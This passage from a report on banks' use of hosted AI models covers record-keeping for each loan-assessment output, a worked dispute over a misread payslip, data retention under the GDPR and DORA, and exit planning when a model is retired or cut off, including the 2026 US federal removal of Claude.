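For training data, the bank can keep only the supplier's descriptions, such as the public summary and the downstream documentation. The advice applies in full to data that the bank controls. Paul and Nandy's framework records the source of each fine-tuning example, stores a hash of the document collection that a system searches, and logs what the system retrieved for each request. If the loan tool consulted the bank's income rules before answering, the bank should log which version the tool used.

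### A record for each output

The entries below are for an invented application from 12 May 2027. The applicant normally takes home €2,400 a month. In April the employer recovered a €400 salary advance, so that month's payslip shows net pay of €2,000.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Full dated name | Shows whether the bank asked for a pinned version or an alias |
| Returned model | The same name | Shows which version an alias pointed to |
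| Provider fingerprint | None returned | Can reveal a change in the serving setup |
| Time | 10:14:07 UTC, with the provider's request number | Links the output to incident reports and to the provider's own logs |
| Region | Ireland | Shows where the supplier processed the data |
| Prompt template | Version 14, with its hash | Recovers the exact instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Payslip, bank statement and lender's letter, each with a hash; income rules, version 6 | Recovers what the model received |
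| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, output limit, API version | Rules out a changed default |
| Output | Net income 2,000; debts 9,000; repayments 450 | Shows the answer before any correction |
| Human action | Officer 0382 opened the payslip, changed nothing and refused the loan at 10:31 | Shows who decided, and on what evidence |
| Test report in force | T-2027-03, approved on 2 April 2027 | Shows what the bank knew about the version |
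| Provider documentation in force | Copies saved on 15 March 2027 | Shows what the provider had disclosed |

The provider fingerprint is a short code that some APIs return with each answer. OpenAI introduced one in 2023 to signal changes in its serving setup. The code is only what the provider chooses to report, unlike the hash of the weights that an auditor can request, so an unchanged code is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

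The bank should store or hash the documents in the form it sent them to the model. Its software may have shrunk a scan or removed the applicant's name first, so a payslip that is legible in the credit file could have been too blurry to read when it reached the model.

Many firms record too little about what the human reviewer did. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and that the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and the route for escalating a problem. "Approved by lending team" provides none of these. The entry must also show whether the officer saw the payslip or only the ratio. Article 20 of DORA's standards requires the bank to keep its records of user identities after a contract ends, so it can still establish who officer 0382 was if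 that officer has left.

Storing these records costs little. At 200 applications a day and 250 working days a year, the bank creates 50,000 records annually. If each takes 20 kilobytes, excluding the scans already in the credit file, a year's records take up about one gigabyte.

### A refusal disputed 18 months later

The applicant was already repaying €450 a month and wanted a loan that would add €300. With the model's income figure, the ratio was 750 / 2,000, or 37.5%, above the bank's 35% limit. The arithmetic check passed because gross pay of €3,400 minus deductions of €1,400 equals €2,000.

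The provider retires the version on 22 January 2028. On 13 November 2028 the applicant complains that the bank got the income wrong. A bank that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted this log a year earlier.

With the full record, staff can answer the main question without running any model. They reread the payslip, find the recovered advance and recalculate the ratio as 750 / 2,400, or 31.25%. The application met the bank's limit, so the bank should withdraw its reason for the refusal and offer a new assessment.

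The record also helps to show where the error arose. Template 14 included an instruction to leave out one-off payments and deductions, so the model's answer was wrong under the bank's instructions. If the template had specified only "net pay", €2,000 would have been correct and the fault would have been the template writer's. The officer had opened the payslip and could have noticed the advance, so the bank can't blame the model alone. The test report shows that the bank tested this version before using it, which matters to a supervisor but doesn't justify the refusal.

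The bank can also search its records for other applicants who were wrongly refused. If it finds 80 refusals from the same model version where the payslips showed unusually high deductions, staff can reread those payslips in about 13 hours, at ten minutes each.

The record leaves several things unproved:

- **The weights.** The returned name is only a label. The bank's monitoring results from that week, or an audit that covered it, would be better evidence that the approved version was running.
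- **The cause.** Nothing in the record explains why the model ignored the instruction about one-off deductions, or whether retraining introduced the fault.
- **The provider's side.** A filter or a faulty server may have affected the request without leaving a trace in the reply.

An applicant can normally get an adequate explanation without these answers. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. It gives the applicant a right to human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related right under data protection law, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. It held that people subject to automated decisions must be able to understand which of their data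 the company used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough. "We took your income as €2,000 because we missed a one-off deduction" is a far better explanation than a description of the model's weights.

### Why running it again settles little

The applicant's lawyer may ask the bank to run the payslip through the model again. But the version that first read it no longer exists, and testing its successor would show only how the successor reads payslips.

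A rerun would prove little even if the version were still available, because the model's answers vary slightly at a temperature of zero. One reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Other customers' requests can change the order in which the server adds numbers. If the resulting difference changes one token, every later token may change too.

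In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the serving software so that the number of requests in a batch no longer affected the calculation, and all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank that runs open weights itself could do the same, but a customer of a hosted model can't change the supplier's serving software.

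The input can change too. Paul and Nandy note that a system that searches a document collection selects material again for each request, so the same question may reach the model with different context. A template that inserts the current date has a similar effect.

Suppose the retired version had misread this payslip in one run out of ten. The chance that 20 reruns would all be correct is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

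Twenty correct answers would therefore not show that the bank's log was wrong. A repeated error would be more informative, because it would show that the version could make that mistake.

### How long to keep the records

A long retention period helps applicants who complain late, but it leaves the bank holding the payslips of people it turned away. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets a firm keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act doesn't override this limit, and its six-month rule doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A bank that wants to keep personal data longer than six months needs its own reason.

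DORA's standards also require the bank to delete some data and keep other data. Article 11 requires a process for securely deleting data that the bank no longer needs, including data stored elsewhere. The Council of the European Union's corrected text of Article 22 requires the bank to keep evidence about ICT incidents, but no longer than necessary.

BaFin's case study suggests deleting past interactions in line with the GDPR when a firm retires an AI assistant. A bank that did this automatically whenever it retired a model version would have destroyed the evidence in the disputed case ten months before the complaint. The GDPR lets a firm keep data it needs for legal claims, so the retention period should depend on when claims expire, not on when the model is retired. In Germany, for example, the standard limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned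 of the claim. A claim over the May 2027 refusal would normally expire at the end of 2030.

The bank can reduce the conflict by splitting each record:

| Part | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's documents, the model's answer and the officer's action | Until claims expire, with access for complaints staff only after the first year | The bank needs them to defend or correct the decision |
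| Model version, template, settings and region, without the application number or exact time | Ten years | They no longer identify an applicant |
| Test reports and the supplier's documentation | Ten years | They match the period for which signatories of the Code of Practice keep their own documentation |
| The supplier's copies of requests and answers | As short as the contract allows | The bank has its own copy |

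The exact time has to be removed because someone could match it with records in another system and identify the applicant. Because the supplier deletes its copy quickly, the bank can't ask for it later, so the bank's own logging has to work from the first day.

If the bank refuses 40% of its 50,000 applications a year, it will hold documents from about 70,000 refused applicants after three and a half years. Perhaps a few hundred of them will ever complain, but a leak could harm all 70,000. The bank could keep the payslip and delete the bank statements, which reveal far more about a person's life. It would then have less evidence if an applicant disputed the repayments figure, so it should first check how often past complaints have depended on that figure.

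## Planning for the loss or retirement of a model

When the applicant complained in November 2028, the version that had misread the payslip had been retired for ten months. Providers normally announce retirements in advance, so the bank can plan the move. But a government order or commercial dispute can also cut a customer off from all of a provider's models within days.

### When the bank may leave

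Under Article 28(7) of DORA (EUR-Lex), every ICT contract must let the firm terminate on four grounds:

| Ground | Example for the loan tool |
|---|---|
| A significant breach of law or of the contract | The cloud platform moves the bank to a new version without the agreed notice |
| Circumstances, found through monitoring, that could alter the performance of the function | A new version misreads a common payslip layout, or a rival buys the model provider |
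| Proven weaknesses in the supplier's ICT risk management | An audit finds that engineers can replace pinned weights without leaving a record |
| The supervisor can no longer supervise the firm effectively because of the contract | The supplier refuses to let the supervisor inspect the service |

A right to terminate is of little use if the bank has no other way to process the 200 applications that will arrive the next morning. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 28(8) therefore requires an exit strategy that lets the bank leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving customers a worse service. The bank must document and test its exit plan, identify alternatives, and be able to move its data out securely. The strategy must also cover a decline in quality, such as when a financially healthy provider supplies a new model that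 reads payslips badly.

Article 30(3)(f) requires the contract to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves. The Commission's 2024 regulation on ICT contracts also requires the exit plan to be realistic, with a timetable that fits the termination terms. Suppose the transition period is 90 days. If the bank needs 30 days to choose and sign up a new provider, and then the 74 days it takes to test and approve a version, the move will take 104 days, which is 14 days longer than the transition period.

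A transition clause can also fail when the bank needs it most, because a supplier that is insolvent or under government order may be unable to keep providing the model.

### Why a model is harder to replace than a server

A replacement model may read the same payslip differently, and the bank has adjusted much of its process to the old model. A failed server is easier to replace, because the bank can install the same program on another server and expect the same figures.

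For example, by version 14, the bank's instruction template contains wording that developers added to correct the first model's mistakes. A second model may not need those corrections, or may follow them too literally.

Thresholds are easier to overlook. Suppose the model rates its confidence in each file from 0 to 100, and the bank sends files rated below 80 to staff. The old model gets 12 of the 200 daily files wrong, and the threshold catches nine of them. The new model is just as accurate but rarely gives a rating below 90, so the threshold catches only one, and the number of errors that get past it rises from three to 11 a day.

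Loan officers may also have adapted to the old model by learning to double-check bonuses and trust the net pay figure. Those habits are wrong if the next model handles bonuses well but confuses gross and net pay. The bank's validation evidence doesn't apply to the next model either, because its test report and its monitor's reference answers describe only one version.

### Four fallbacks

The costs and times below are illustrative.

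| Fallback | Cost of keeping it ready | Delay | Loss of quality | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older pinned version | Very low | Minutes | Small and already measured | The provider retires it, or the bank loses the provider |
| A second provider, kept tested | About 25 staff-days a year, plus a second contract | Hours | Known from the latest test | Both models depend on the same cloud platform, and it goes down |
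| Open weights that the bank runs | High: processors, engineers and security work | Hours if already running, otherwise weeks | Depends on the model; the bank must measure it | The bank lacks the staff or computing capacity |
| Manual work | Low, apart from regular practice | A day | Few systematic errors, but slower decisions | The outage lasts too long |

At ten minutes a file, reading 200 applications a day takes about 33 hours, or five people's work. Approving a replacement takes 74 days, or about 53 working days. If staff had to read the applications for that long, it would take them about 1,770 hours and, at €40 an hour, cost about €71,000. With only three trained readers, the bank could handle 126 applications a day, and 740 applicants would be waiting after ten working days.

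Keeping the second provider tested costs about €7,500 a year at the same hourly rate. On staff costs alone, this pays for itself only if the bank expects to lose its model at least once about every nine years. But that calculation leaves out the applicants' wait, and Article 28(8) doesn't allow the bank to save money by giving them a worse service. A second provider is the best main fallback for the loan tool, with manual work to cover the first day. Manual work is enough for the email assistant.

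With open weights, the bank holds the file, so nobody else can alter or retire the model. But the bank must then secure and maintain it, as with any model on its own premises. If the model has a fault, the bank must work around it or train the model further. The model won't keep up as payslips change, so the bank will eventually need a newer one. If a government bans a developer's products, having a copy of the weights doesn't make it lawful to use them.

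### Three vendors, one model

Article 29 of DORA requires the bank to assess concentration risk before signing a contract for a critical or important function. The bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the new contract would leave it with several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected suppliers. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, and assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

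Suppose the bank uses three products:

| Product | Contract with | How the model reaches it | Does the DORA register show the model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan document reader | Cloud platform | Directly from the platform | Yes, at rank 2 |
| Fraud-alert summaries | Security vendor | Through a second cloud platform | Yes, at rank 3, if the vendor disclosed it |
| Complaint sorting | Software vendor | Through the model provider's API | Probably not, because the function isn't critical |

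A search for the bank's direct suppliers finds three unconnected companies, but their products all depend on the same model and would stop working if it did. The bank's exit plans may miss this because it writes a separate plan for each contract. Doing the work manually would take 33 hours a day for loans, perhaps 25 for fraud alerts and 20 for complaints. Five trained reserve staff could cover the loss of any one product, but the bank would need 12 to cover the loss of all three. It should therefore also list its products by underlying model, including those that don't need their own exit plan.

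The US government had a chain of this kind. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a security tool from Andesite AI that used Claude Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. That entry named the model, but the Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, even though about 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products.

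BaFin also mentions dependence on a few providers as a strategic risk of AI. The concern extends beyond AI. In *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, Alexander (February 2026) reported that regulators and chief risk officers saw technology concentration as a barrier to resilience.

### How US agencies lost Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to do so, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

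The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that the determination was made on 3 March, the company was notified on 4 March, and an order on 6 March required its products to be removed within 180 days.

| Customer | What it had to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
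| State Department | Switch its internal chatbot to another provider's model | Days; staff had until 6 March to move their custom tools |
| Treasury | Move about 100 engineers to other coding tools | Days |
| Health and Human Services | Turn off Claude and direct staff to ChatGPT and Gemini | Immediate, but planning for other affected systems came afterwards |
| NASA | Find replacements for the model in two chatbots | Up to six months |
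| Pentagon | Remove Claude from classified and other systems | About seven months |

The State Department switched quickly partly because it had designed its chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, a source told FedScoop. But Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older GPT-4.1 left the chatbot with data ending in May 2024 instead of June 2025. OpenAI will also drop GPT-4.1 from its own API in January 2027, so a customer that chose it as an emergency replacement in March 2026 would have to move again within 11 months. The bank should therefore track its fallback model's retirement date too.

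The Pentagon took much longer. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Air Force Research Laboratory also told its contractors to find and remove Anthropic products by 1 September (TechNews (2026), *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*).

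*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, 213 days after the removal order. The work took longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems. A week later, the technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system had used Claude, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, so it had a reason to say the change went smoothly.

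Customers couldn't wait for the courts to settle whether the designation was lawful. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, so the supplier's ability to change the model was part of the legal case for removing it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and in November Morse thought the full court would probably agree to it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels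 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The order did not apply to European banks, but a software vendor that supplied both a bank and the Pentagon might have found it simplest to replace Claude for all its customers.

A commercial dispute can cut off access even faster. In June 2025 the coding-tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf turned to other companies that hosted the same models, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. A second host is a cheap fallback if the bank has a dispute with the first, but it does not help if the developer withdraws the model from every host.

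### Third parties in the first DORA incident report

Nearly a third of the major ICT incidents that firms reported under DORA in 2025 began with a third party. ESMA puts the total from all causes at 0.18 incidents per firm, so at that rate the average firm would report one caused by a third party about every 17 years. A large bank with hundreds of suppliers should expect them far more often.

The third-party share includes companies' internal ICT providers, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*, so some of these incidents began inside the firm's own group. The Spanish securities regulator's summary, CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), adds that reporting practices differed between countries and sectors. A&O Shearman notes that the direct impact on clients was generally limited.

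About a third of all incidents affected more than one country, which ESMA links to shared infrastructure and services. This is a reason to plan for several products failing together. The figures don't measure how likely the bank is to lose a model, since a provider can retire one on schedule without causing an incident.

### An exit test

The bank should test the loss of all the provider's models, because if a test removes only one version, staff can switch to another from the same provider. To limit the risk of the test, the bank can withhold the models from a tenth of live applications, or 20 a day, and process the rest as normal.

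| Step | What the bank does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut off access | Blocks the provider's models on a morning that the lending team doesn't know in advance | Staff start the exit plan within an hour |
| 2. Find every use | Lists all products that depend on the provider, including through vendors | The list is ready in four hours and matches network logs and vendors' written answers |
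| 3. Switch | Moves the affected applications to the fallback | The service is back within 24 hours, the recovery time in the DORA register |
| 4. Check accuracy | Runs the fallback on the current private test files | It reads net income correctly on 99.5% of payslips overall and 98% for each common layout |
| 5. Check capacity | Sends copies of all 200 daily applications to the fallback for a week | No application waits longer than one working day |
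| 6. Secure the records | Exports its logs and settings, and has the supplier delete a batch of test data | Staff can trace 20 past outputs without the supplier, which confirms the deletion in writing |
| 7. Time the full exit | Adds up the days needed to contract, test and approve a permanent replacement | The total fits within the transition period |

If the fallback narrowly fails step 4, the bank could still use it for a short time with staff checking every income figure, but it should record the test as failed. The bank should repeat the test every year and rerun step 4 whenever the fallback model changes. During a real exit, it also has to freeze other changes, as in an ordinary version test. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) includes such a freeze before the move begins.

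### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

Supervisors have published little about how well firms' exit plans work, and even less about plans for AI models. The European Central Bank's non-binding 2025 guide on cloud outsourcing recommends that an exit plan include milestones, required skills, and estimates of time and cost. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance vendor, that many firms mistake a termination clause for an exit plan. Copla has a product to sell, but the US agencies' experience supports its point. Health and Human Services switched Claude off before telling its divisions to start identifying dependencies and alternatives.

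An auditor who reads the bank's plan should be suspicious if:

- it names "another leading provider" but the bank has no account there and no test report
- the fallback's last test used a version that has since been retired
- the only test was a meeting at which managers talked through the steps
- every scenario begins with months of notice
- several plans rely on the same reserve staff, or on the same second model
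- nobody in the lending team has read a full set of documents by hand in the past year

The last problem gets worse as the tool improves, because staff get less practice at the work they would have to take over. The bank can prevent this by having each reserve reader process ten files by hand every month, which takes less than two hours. It can also use the results to check the model's answers.
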